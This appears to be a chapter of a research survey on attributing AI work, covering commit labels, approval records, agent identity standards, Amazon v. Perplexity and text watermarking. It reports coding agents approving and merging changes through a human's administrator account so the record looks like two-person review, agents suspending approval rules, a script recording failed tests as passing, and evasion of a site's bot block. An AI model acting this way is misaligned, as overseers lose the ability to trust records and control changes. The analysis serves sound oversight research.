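Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, studied a much smaller set of 14,300 GitHub commits and reports "widespread AI usage (95.2% of commits)". The figure is so high because Kraishan collected the commits by searching commit messages for the names of AI tools and for phrases such as "ai generated", taking up to 1,000 results per search term. Almost every commit in the sample was therefore bound to mention AI, and commits by developers who used AI without saying so were very unlikely to be included.

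A commit message can also mention an AI tool that wasn't used to write the code. Kraishan's 95.2% includes 9,260 commits (64.8% of the sample) that name a tool without crediting it with anything. His example is "Adding Copilot support", a feature a human could have written alone. Only 29.5% of the commits explicitly credited an AI with producing something, and another 1.0% acknowledged its help. Even the 29.5% isn't the share of AI users who disclose their use, because those who don't disclose it are missing from the sample.

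Kraishan's comparison between tools is more informative. Developers who mentioned Claude credited it explicitly in 80.5% of commits, compared with 9.0% for Copilot. Kraishan thinks such differences are strategic, with developers weighing honesty against the scrutiny it brings. Explicitly labeled commits drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments. Vendor defaults are a simpler explanation for much of the gap. Claude Code adds a credit to its commits by default, whereas VS Code had no setting for a Copilot trailer until March 2026, after his sample ended. The defaults may also help explain why explicit credit rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40% in late 2025, since Claude Code's first commits in the census date from March 2025.

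In *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution*, Parreira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) examined a Cornell Tech course in which students build interactive devices. They downloaded 181,555 commits from the course's repositories for 2022, 2023 and 2025. After removing commits made by instructors and bots or outside the autumn terms, they had 23,065 student commits in 203 repositories. None had a trailer listing an AI agent as co-author. Removing bots would have excluded any commit that an agent made under its own account, but not student commits with such a trailer.

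The students had certainly used AI, and many said so. The course required them to disclose it in their README files, which describe each project, and teaching assistants graded those files. In 2025, 66% of active repositories named an AI tool in the README. This overstates the help students got with coding, because some of the tools, such as the language model Llama, could have been parts of the devices they built. A better comparison is the 42% of repositories whose README credited an AI with a specific contribution. One student wrote of using Claude "to help me tinker the code". Anyone who looked only at the commits would have missed these disclosures.

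### When a count is a lower bound

Researchers often treat the number of labeled commits as a lower bound on AI work, on the grounds that some AI work has no label. This is only safe if false labels are rare. Write *L* for the number of commits with an AI label, *F* for the number of those labels that are false, and *M* for the number of AI commits with no label. The true number of AI commits is then

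*L* − *F* + *M*.

The count *L* is too low if *M* is larger than *F*, and too high if *M* is smaller. No human made a commit in the MIP* = RE project, so *F* had to be zero and the count of 788 was a valid lower bound, though far below the true 2,778.

Suppose a team makes 1,000 commits, of which AI agents produce 200, and 60 of those 200 are labeled. The count of 60 is a lower bound on the number of AI commits. Then an editor update adds a Copilot trailer to 250 commits that people wrote themselves. The count rises to 310, which is more than the 200 commits that AI produced, and precision, the share of labeled commits that AI produced, falls to 19%.

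Subtracting the false labels restores the lower bound, since *L* − *F* is 60 in both cases. To estimate *F*, the team would have to check a random sample of labeled commits against something other than their messages, such as saved agent sessions. Estimating *M* is harder because unlabeled AI commits look like everyone else's. (Whether their style gives them away is a question for a later section.)

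A genuine label is decent evidence that somebody used a particular agent on a project by a certain date. Trends in label counts are less reliable, because a vendor can change the count by changing a default setting. The number of commits is also a poor measure of how much work an agent did. Students in the Cornell Tech course made a median of 49 commits each in 2025, up from 31 in 2023. Parreira and colleagues point out that agents may have committed after every small change under the students' names.

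The most serious mistake is to treat unlabeled commits as human work. In the MIP* = RE project, that would credit the researchers with 1,990 commits they didn't make.

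## Can an approval record show whether a person decided?

Unreliable labels would matter less if a second person checked every change, whether a human or an AI wrote it. Many companies require this under separation of duties, where one person makes a change, another approves it, and neither can put it into use alone. In the address example, the developer's colleague approved the pull request. An auditor who finds that approval on GitHub will normally take it as proof that a second person looked at the function.

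GitHub's approval record contains an account, a verdict, a time and the exact revision (version of the code) the verdict applies to. It has never contained what the reviewer read or understood. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four coding agents with the terms that providers set for their users. The terms generally make users responsible for checking AI output, but Farrag and Saber found no record in any documented workflow that would show someone had checked it. GitHub's audit log doesn't include whether a review approved the change or only commented on it, though the pull request does.

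An auditor could at least assume that somebody had been at the keyboard. That assumption fails when agents act through people's accounts.

### The Bashi AI study

Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, measured how often this happened at his own company, Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyse borrowers' confidential financial documents. Bashi was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects customer data. Under SOC 2, a company should authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way. The standard doesn't prescribe review by two people, but Bashi chose to use approvals by someone other than the author as its evidence.

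The engineering team was Manji, the technical lead, and two engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another did the merges. None of the sessions had its own GitHub account. They used Manji's, which had administrator rights.

Manji analysed all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. He compared GitHub's records with the saved transcripts of his agent sessions, which went back to 14 September. For each approval or merge, he looked for a command that an agent had run shortly before and that would have caused it. He checked 30 of these matches by hand, and 29 were right.

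Manji estimates that agents had a part in at least 657 of the 786 pull requests (84%). Only 229 of those had an explicit AI label. He inferred the other 428 because they came from his account, which agents nearly always operated. The transcripts support this inference. They could cover 342 of the unlabeled requests from his account, and an agent had opened 330 of them.

The team began working under the approval rule on 28 September. From then until the study ended, Manji's account approved 86 of his colleagues' pull requests, and agents submitted all 86 approvals. Most went through a script that approved a request only if its tests had passed. His account also made 317 of the period's 332 merges (excluding automatic updates to outside software), and the transcripts link at least 286 of those to an agent.

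From 3 October the team stopped making exceptions to the rule. It then merged 263 pull requests into the main codebase, all with a valid approval from an account other than the author's. These are the accounts that gave the approvals:

| Valid approval came from | Who opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account only | Manji's account, operated by agents | 185 |
| An engineer's account only | The other engineer's account | 7 |
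| Manji's account only, operated by an agent | An engineer's account, with an AI label on the work | 57 |
| Manji's account only, operated by an agent | An engineer's account, with no AI label | 14 |
| Total | | 263 |

An agent submitted the only approval for 71 merges (27%). In 57 of them, an agent had also worked on the change, but GitHub showed one person approving another person's work.

The 27% includes changes that Manji had decided on himself before telling an agent to pass on his decision, as well as changes he had left to agents with instructions to review critically. He kept no note of which were which, so the number of the 71 that lacked a human decision is unknown. It is also uncertain whether a human decided on each of the other 192 merges, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. One engineer told him that review agents read the changes, run the tests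 and draft the review, and that the engineer then checks their findings and decides what to post.

The study covers one small firm for twelve weeks, and the rule was fully in force for only two of them. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, manages the two engineers he surveyed, and used Claude to help analyse the data and write the paper. No auditor has assessed the evidence. These are good reasons not to apply the 27% to other companies. But Manji had little to gain from reporting that his own approvals can't be traced to a decision, and one case is enough to establish the basic finding that agents using two people's accounts can produce a record that looks like the work of two people.

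### Why no source contains the decision

Manji set out which source establishes each step of a change that his account approved and merged:

| Step | What establishes it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the change | AI labels, and the command in the transcript that opened the pull request | How much of it an agent wrote |
| Reviewing the code | The transcript of the agent's review, and the engineers' survey answers | What any person read |
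| Deciding to accept it | Nothing | Whether Manji or an agent decided |
| Submitting the approval | GitHub for the account, the transcript for the agent | Nothing |
| Carrying out the merge | GitHub for the account, the transcript for the agent or script | Who gave the instruction |

The third row is empty because a decision leaves a trace only if someone records it. An agent sends GitHub the same command whether it is passing on Manji's decision or acting on its own assessment. A transcript of Manji telling the agent to approve a particular request would be better evidence, but he doesn't report how many such instructions he gave, and they wouldn't show that he had read the code.

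This also affects what researchers can learn from public projects. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) classified 29,585 pull requests involving AI tools by who started the work and who merged it. They concluded that humans still hold almost all the authority to merge, and warned that when automation carries out a merge, the log doesn't identify the decision-maker. Bashi's records suggest that this warning should extend to merges from human accounts. Chung and Hassan counted an account as human unless GitHub listed it as a bot or its name resembled a bot's or an AI tool's, so Manji's merges would presumably have counted as human.

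An approval record can misstate a decision that a person certainly made. One of Bashi's engineers approved two pull requests "with one precondition", that a faulty figure be fixed. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it recorded two ordinary ones, and Manji's account merged both requests without the fix.

Some approvals now come openly from an AI. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the number a project requires, though this option is off by default. A similar product from Cursor can approve changes below a risk level that the customer sets. Farrag and Saber point out that Cursor's terms nonetheless make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions. In these cases a person set a general policy, perhaps months earlier, but did not decide whether to accept the particular change.

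### What the core gate property can reveal

Manji also checked whether the approval rule had worked as intended. He defined a "core gate property", which a merge has if both an approval and a passing test came before it and both applied to the exact revision that the team merged. The check uses only GitHub's records and has four steps:

1. Find the approvals that accounts other than the author's gave before the merge, ignoring any that GitHub or the reviewer later withdrew or replaced.
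2. Confirm that at least one of them names the final revision.
3. Find every run of the required test on that revision that started before the merge, and take the latest.
4. Confirm that this run succeeded and finished before the merge.

The exact revision matters because code often changes after someone approves it. If the developer's colleague approves the address function and an agent then adds another commit, the approval applies to code that differs from what customers get. At Bashi, GitHub cancelled approvals because the code had changed on 84 of the 332 pull requests merged after 28 September, and reviewers approved all but one of them again before the merge.

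Before 28 September, only 103 of 391 merges (26%) had the property. The others nearly always failed because they lacked a valid approval. In the week when the team made exceptions, 41 of 59 merges had the property. After that, all 263 merges into the main codebase had it.

GitHub was supposed to enforce the same conditions, so the check is most useful for finding merges where enforcement failed or didn't apply. It found merges where agents with administrator rights had suspended the rule, where a script had recorded failed tests as passing, and where the code went into working branches (side copies of the code) that the rule didn't cover. Manji notes that people could cause all of these failures without AI, but that agents ran the routines involved far more often. The check needs about a thousand automated queries for 786 pull requests, so a company could easily run it every week.

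The check can't reveal who decided. All 71 merges that rested on an agent-submitted approval passed, because the approval came from the right kind of account, at the right time, for the right revision. An auditor who saw 263 passes out of 263 would have good evidence that the rule had worked, but no evidence that people had applied it. The check also doesn't examine what the required test contains, so a run could still pass if someone had removed half of the test's contents.

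### How much attention does an approval carry?

If an auditor could establish that a person had clicked "approve" every time, how much would that show about whether the person decided? The evidence covers permission prompts, in which an agent asks before it runs a command or changes a file, and reviews of finished code.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts, up from 93% in its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve those too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving rather than growing trust.

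An experiment can test whether people review commands carefully by including one that nobody should approve. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

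Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with that automated check, so it had an interest in human review looking bad. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. I would not rely on the 13.6% figure for developers working on a live product, but the decline over a session is what I would expect from fatigue.

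Developers' own reports point the same way. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. (Even this survey had an attribution problem: the researchers threw out five responses that identified themselves as coming from bots or language models.)

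An approval prompt may show a command without showing its effect, so reading it closely doesn't always help. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but whoever approves it also approves whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompts had given them too little information.

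For code review, the evidence is more mixed. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in their last tenth of reviews than in their first tenth. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects did not rise. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of code quality. If the agents had improved, approving more of their work with fewer comments would have been reasonable. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), predicted that the wording of comments would also show declining effort, but didn't find this.

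*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend. The share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human work. But for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human ones. If that developer counts as a second person, agents' work gets more independent review than people's work; if not, it gets less. For its own Copilot agent, GitHub doesn't count the approval of the person who requested the work.

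Counts of missing reviews can also mislead. A person who reads a change carefully and merges it without commenting leaves no review to count. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, report that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests had no recorded review. In projects where they could compare agents' pull requests with people's, however, 29% of agents' and 35% of people's had none. The clearer difference was in who did the reviewing. Among pull requests that got a review, humans alone reviewed 25% of people's but only 8% of agents'.

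Review times are mostly waiting times, so they are a weak measure of attention. Before agents were common, the median time from submission to acceptance was under four hours at Google and under 24 hours in a group of large open-source projects, according to studies cited in *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025). In Yu and colleagues' data, comments became fewer while the median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests sat longer in a queue.

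The length of a review is no better as a measure of whether a person decided. One of Bashi's engineers approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. Typing that much so quickly would be hard, but the engineer who uses review agents had explained that the agents draft such texts. Both engineers told Manji that testing the change against something outside the code itself, such as real data, made a review worthwhile.

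### Which remedies has anyone tried?

Manji lists eight remedies. Three days after the study ended, only one was in regular use:

| Remedy | Status at Bashi |
|---|---|
| Give agents their own identities, count only people's approvals, and let only people change the rules | Planned |
| Require someone other than the last person to change the code to approve that change | Planned |
| Name the agent session in every review and merge message | Planned |
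| Decide which branches the approval rule covers | Planned |
| Make merge scripts read the required test on the exact revision | In use |
| Run the core gate check on a schedule | Run once, for the study |
| Log every change to the rules, with who made it and why | Not tested |
| Ask reviewers periodically what they read and what they rely on | Asked once, for the study |

The remedy in use prevents a script from mistaking a failed test for a passed one, but it doesn't show who decided. The first item, separate identities (covered in the next section), matters most for that, but it is not enough by itself. On GitHub, the permission that lets an agent open pull requests also lets it submit reviews, so an agent with its own identity could still supply the required approval. Manji therefore suggests a list of "code owners" that contains only people, and a rule that one of them must approve.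 Agents could still comment, but their approvals wouldn't count.

This works only if agents can't use the owners' logins. A note of who made a decision also proves little if an agent can write it. Manji recommends that the person approve through an identity that no agent holds, and that the team state what such an approval means. At Bashi, one engineer's approval meant that the engineer had checked the review agents' findings and accepted the change, but had not necessarily read every line. Manji also plans to tell the auditor about the approvals that agents submitted.

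These measures would show that a person clicked, but not that the person thought about the change, and a click alone may not satisfy a law that requires meaningful human involvement. Only the last remedy in the table concerns attention, and it depends on reviewers describing their own habits accurately. Anthropic's experiment suggests a more direct test, though Manji doesn't propose it. A company could occasionally plant a known fault in a pull request, make sure the fault can't reach customers, and count how many reviewers approve the request.

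## Can AI agents be given identities separate from their users?

GitHub recorded Manji as the approver of pull requests that his agents had approved, because they were using his login. Most online services would have done the same. A service can't observe who is at the keyboard, so it identifies users by a secret sent with each request, such as a password, an access token (a string that a program presents instead of a password) or a cookie (a string that a website gives the browser at login and the browser sends back with every later request). Any person or program that presents the secret gets the same access and is logged under the same name.

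Agentic browsers rely on the user's own credentials. The user types an instruction like "buy me the cheapest 12-pack", and an AI model clicks the links and fills in the forms. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical blog post, explains that the model usually runs on the vendor's server, while the browser on the user's computer communicates with the shop. The model doesn't need access to the password or cookies, because the browser attaches them to the model's requests. An agent that shares the user's browser, password and cookies is, in the post's words, "basically the user".

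### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

OAuth is a widely used set of standards for giving a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for a program to act for a user. Under impersonation, the program's token identifies only the user, so the service receiving it can't tell the program from the user. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity and the token identifies both.

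Suppose the developer from the address example wants an agent to change something on her company's code server. The agent sends two tokens to the company's authorization server, the system that issues credentials. One identifies her and the other identifies the agent. The authorization server checks them, and may also look for a "may_act" entry in her token that permits this agent to act for her. It then issues a new token, which the agent sends with its requests to the code server. The important part of that token would be something like this:

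```json
{
  "aud": "code-server",
  "sub": "developer@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent@example.com" }
}
```

Here "aud" (audience) is the service the token is for, "sub" (subject) is the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" (actor) is the agent. If the coding agent hands the job to a testing agent, the next token can list the testing agent as the actor, with the coding agent nested inside that entry. The service must ignore the earlier actors when deciding whether to allow an action, but anyone reviewing the request later can use them to trace how it came about.

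The code server can now log both the developer's name and the agent's, though the standard doesn't require it to. Naming the agent is also optional. If the agent sends only the developer's token, delegation is impossible and the new token identifies only the developer.

The "act" field names the actor but doesn't show whether it is a human or an AI. In the standard's example, the actor is admin@example.com, which could be either. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes adding a field that classifies the actor and defining the existing fields precisely. McGuinness argues that without such rules, companies fall back on their own conventions, and one company's system may be unable to interpret another's tokens. RFC 8693 is a finished proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules. McGuinness's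 proposal was an individual's draft from April 2026, due to expire on 1 November unless a new version replaced it.

### Accounts that belong to the agent

A company can also give the agent an account in the directory it uses for its staff. Microsoft announced a product for this, Entra Agent ID, in May 2025. The agent logs in with its own credentials, its name goes into the log, and an administrator can block the agent without locking out a person. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a proposed project about identifying and authorising AI agents.

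Unlike a borrowed login, an agent's own account shows the agent in the record but may omit the person. Perplexity, an AI search company, had this problem in 2024 with "Buy with Pro", a feature that ordered goods from Amazon through a few accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon's lawyer complained in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that customers could have trouble returning what they had bought that way. Perplexity agreed to stop.

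Listing a responsible employee for each agent helps, but not when several people give the agent tasks. In that case, the log needs to name whoever requested each action. Giving an agent its own account also doesn't help if the agent keeps using a person's login, which is easier for many developers because it requires no setup.

### GitHub's fields for agent activity

According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), every commit by Copilot's cloud agent lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Each commit also has a trailer linking to the log of the session that produced it.

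Companies can find the agent's other actions in their audit log. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* explains the main fields:

| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| action | What the agent did | pull_request.create |
| actor_is_agent | Whether the actor is an AI agent | true |
| agent_session_id | The session that caused the event, if there was one | A long identifier |
| user | The person who set the agent going | octocat |

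This is more informative than a shared login, because an investigator can start from an unexpected pull request and find both the person and the session. But an owner who filters the log for Copilot's activity sees only the last 180 days, so a company that wants a longer history has to export the log. Farrag and Saber distinguish records that stay in a repository indefinitely from those that expire with a log, and here the commit's author line will outlast the audit entry.

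The fields also work only when GitHub can identify the actor as an agent. If Claude Code runs on the developer's laptop and uses her login, GitHub receives what looks like an ordinary request from her and presumably logs it as one. The documentation says that "actor_is_agent" is always true for agent events, so the field can identify an action as an agent's but provides no positive evidence that any other action was a human's.

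### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposal for identifying agents to sites that don't share a company directory with them, such as online shops. The company that runs an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one at a standard address on its website, and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes a "Signature-Agent" header that helps the receiving site find the published key. The site uses the published key to check the signature, and can then log the agent's operator beside the customer's account name.

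Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts in May 2025 as a way to identify bots and authenticate crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is the current version. An IETF working group adopted it as its own document on 1 September 2026, but it is still a draft.

A valid signature is strong evidence that the key holder sent the request, but a missing one is little evidence that a person did, since an agent posing as a person can leave it out. The signature also identifies a company's software rather than the customer, so the site still needs the login to determine whose order it is.

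Agentic browsers make signing harder. Their requests come from the user's computer, so either the secret key has to be stored there, where the user could copy it, or the vendor's server has to sign every request. The browser would also have to sign only the agent's requests. If it also signed the user's requests, the site would treat a person shopping by hand as a bot.

### Payment mandates

Payments raise a narrower question, which is whether the customer agreed to this purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, answers it with mandates, which are signed records of what the customer authorised. As first published, it treats two situations differently:

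- **The customer is present.** The agent fills a basket, the merchant confirms its contents and price, and the customer signs a "cart mandate" for exactly those goods.
- **The customer is absent.** The customer signs an "intent mandate" beforehand with conditions, such as two concert tickets for at most $200 as soon as they go on sale. The agent buys when something meets them.

A separate "payment mandate" goes to the bank and the card network. It shows that an agent took part and whether the customer was present. In a dispute over the tickets, the bank could compare the purchase with the signed limits.

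A cart mandate is better evidence of agreement than a login because it covers one basket. But like an approval on GitHub, it doesn't show how carefully the customer read the list. An intent mandate shows that the customer set the limits, but the agent may have chosen the seats within them entirely on its own. If the agent presses the ordinary "buy" button in the customer's browser, no mandate exists, and the merchant has a normal order with a saved card.

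### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known dispute about agent identity is over Perplexity's browser, Comet, whose assistant can buy things on Amazon through the customer's own account. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves. Kaba says that Amazon detected Comet's agent in early August 2025, that Perplexity refused Amazon's request to identify it, and that Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that evaded Amazon's block.

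Much of the argument is about the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to each site it visits. Comet used the same string as Google Chrome. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted survey of agents, found no documented technical way for Comet to identify itself and noted that Comet's requests appear to come from the user's home internet address.

Amazon called this a disguise. Educated Guesswork argues that the charge is weak, because browsers have misdescribed themselves for years to stop sites from treating them worse. Chrome's user-agent string includes the names "Mozilla" and "Safari", and the browser Vivaldi mostly sends Chrome's. That is a fair defence of how the string identifies the browser, but it doesn't settle whether Amazon should be able to find out that a model is doing the clicking.

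Amazon has a decent security reason for wanting to know whether a customer or an agent is acting. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions on a web page as if the user had given them. An attacker could make an agent order goods the customer never wanted, and Amazon's log would show the customer placing the order. Educated Guesswork accepts that such attacks are possible but doubts that they are worse than other browser flaws. It also points out that Amazon has a commercial motive, since an agent can ignore the sponsored products that sellers pay Amazon to display.

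Perplexity had an obvious reason not to comply. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the string Amazon wanted would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it. Amazon says it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove Amazon's shop from Comet. Web Bot Auth has the same problem, because operators have little incentive to sign requests to a site that will use the signature to block them.

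Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent in its Comet browser out of Amazon customers' password-protected accounts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused that order before it took effect and threw it out on 4 August.

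The appeal depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The federal law punishes "whoever" does so without authorization, and the judges read that word as meaning a person. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), they held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Comet sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity and gets back instructions, but Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court therefore concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help.

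The court didn't decide whether a shopping agent must identify itself. In a footnote, it left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, and it took no position on other legal claims. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the result could differ for a company that controls its agent more closely or whose own servers contact the site. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing, which left the August ruling in place. The case went back to the lower court because the appeal concerned only the temporary order.

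Amazon's lawyer argued at the hearing that the customer could not be the only one accessing the site, because the agent stops working without its connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the customer's computer, and the agent would then work without the connection. Conversely, the post says a vendor could send the browser commands that the customer never asked for, and these would still reach the shop from the customer's computer. If the amount of control matters legally, Amazon's logs are poor evidence of it, because they would look the same whoever was in control. The evidence would have to come from Perplexity or the customer's machine.

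### When a person runs a command that an AI wrote

Suppose the developer needs to delete some test orders from her company's database. She asks a chatbot for a command, pastes it into a terminal and presses Enter. The command's condition is too broad, so it also deletes 300 real orders.

The database log correctly shows her account, the time and the command. She was logged in as herself, had permission to delete orders, and ran the command. The log doesn't record the chatbot's involvement, although the mistake was in the part the chatbot wrote.

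Separate agent identities can't fix this, because no agent acted. Jones and colleagues say explicitly that neither delegation nor impersonation applies when someone acts directly on their own behalf. The table compares her case with that of an agent operating her browser:

| Remedy | An agent operates her browser | She runs the chatbot's command |
|---|---|---|
| Token with "act" | Names both, if the site accepts such tokens; an ordinary login cookie names only her | Names only her |
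| Agent account | Names the agent, if it logs in as itself; in her session, the log names only her | Names only her |
| GitHub's agent fields | Identify Copilot's own sessions, but presumably not another agent clicking in her browser | No agent event to record |
| Signed web requests | Identify the agent's operator, if the browser signs | No agent request to sign |
| Payment mandate | Shows what she authorised, if the shop and the agent both support it | Irrelevant to a database; if she buys what a chatbot recommended, the order is simply hers |

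Every remedy can work in the browser case if the site and the agent's maker cooperate, but none can show that a chatbot was involved in the other case, even if everyone cooperates. This is because the remedies record who carried out an action, not who composed it.

The database entry would also be identical if she had written the command herself, or if an agent had run it through her login. An investigator who has only that entry can't tell which of the three happened. That makes it harder for the company to prevent a repeat, because training her to write better commands won't help if she didn't write this one.

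Evidence of the chatbot's part has to come from the conversation. *Who was the agent acting on behalf of*, a blog post by the security company Cantina, notes that GitHub's audit log leaves out the prompts people send to Copilot from their own computers. Since July 2026, GitHub has offered some companies a preview of a separate stream of Copilot activity. According to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026), the stream covers prompts, responses and tool calls, including those from code editors such as Visual Studio Code. An investigator could search it for the command and might find it in a response Copilot gave the user two minutes before the deletion.

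That would be convincing only if the investigator also read her prompt, since she might have written the command herself and just asked Copilot to check it. But the search works only for Copilot, and only if the company had already turned the stream on. It would probably miss a command she had reworded before running it, and it would find nothing if she had asked a different chatbot on her phone.

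## Does a text watermark survive copying, pasting and editing?

A text watermark is in the wording itself, whereas logs and labels are kept separately from the text. If a student retypes a chatbot's essay to fool an edit log, the watermark can still be detected because the words and their order haven't changed.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains watermarking with a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and "overcast" and "grey" fit about equally well here. Normally a random number determines which one the model writes. With a watermark, the software calculates that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. The result is sometimes "grey" and sometimes "overcast", so a reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can repeat the calculation at every word and check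 whether the text matches the results more often than it would by chance.

In *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, Raschka says that Claude's watermark calculation uses the four preceding words. His example passage has seven places where either of two words would fit, which makes 128 possible versions. If each choice were a coin flip, a writer without the key would match the word set by the key in all seven places about once in 128 attempts. With 20 such places, it would be about once in a million.

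### How SynthID-Text picks a word

Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. SynthID-Text makes each choice by a knockout tournament. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* sets out the steps:

1. Combine the key with the last few tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
2. Draw candidates at random according to the model's own probabilities: four for two rounds, eight for three, and so on. The same word can come up more than once.
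3. Pair the candidates. In each pair, the one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin flip settles ties.
4. Repeat with the next round's scores until one candidate is left.

Suppose a two-round tournament draws "grey", "overcast", "gloomy" and "grey" again, with these scores:

| Word | Round 1 score | Round 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 1 | 0 |
| overcast | 0 | 1 |
| gloomy | 1 | 1 |

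In the first round, "grey" beats "overcast", and "gloomy" ties with the other "grey". Suppose "gloomy" wins the coin flip. It then beats "grey" in the second round, so the model writes "gloomy". A detector with the key later recomputes the scores of every word in the text. Words that won tournaments have a higher average score than the roughly 0.5 found in unmarked text.

An obscure synonym such as "nubilous" rarely wins because the model rarely draws it. If all four draws are the same word, that word wins regardless of its scores, so it gives the detector no information.

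Real tournaments have more rounds. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival watermark from Meta and compares it with a ten-round version of SynthID-Text. Ten rounds would need 1,024 draws per token, so the software instead adjusts the words' probabilities once per round, which took about 0.6 milliseconds per token.

### How human text dilutes the signal

The arithmetic is easier to follow in an older design, the green list. At each position, the key and the preceding tokens split the vocabulary into favoured ("green") tokens and the rest, and the model gives the favoured ones a small boost. The detector counts them. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, give the standard test:

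*z* = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*))

*T* is the number of tokens, *G* is how many of them are favoured, and *g* is the share of favoured tokens expected in unwatermarked text. The numerator is the surplus of favoured tokens, and the denominator is how much their count typically varies by chance.

Suppose *g* is 0.5 and 75% of the tokens in AI text are favoured. A 400-token text written entirely by the AI has about 300 favoured tokens, compared with 200 expected by chance. The typical variation is √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10, so *z* is (300 − 200) / 10 = 10. If the AI wrote only 100 of the 400 tokens, the expected count is 75 from those tokens plus 150 from the other 300, or 225 in total, and *z* falls to 2.5.

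| Text | AI tokens | All tokens | Expected favoured tokens | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 400 | 400 | 300 | 10 |
| One quarter AI | 100 | 400 | 225 | 2.5 |
| One quarter AI, but longer | 256 | 1,024 | 576 | 4 |
| The same 100 AI tokens in a long human text | 100 | 1,600 | 825 | 1.25 |

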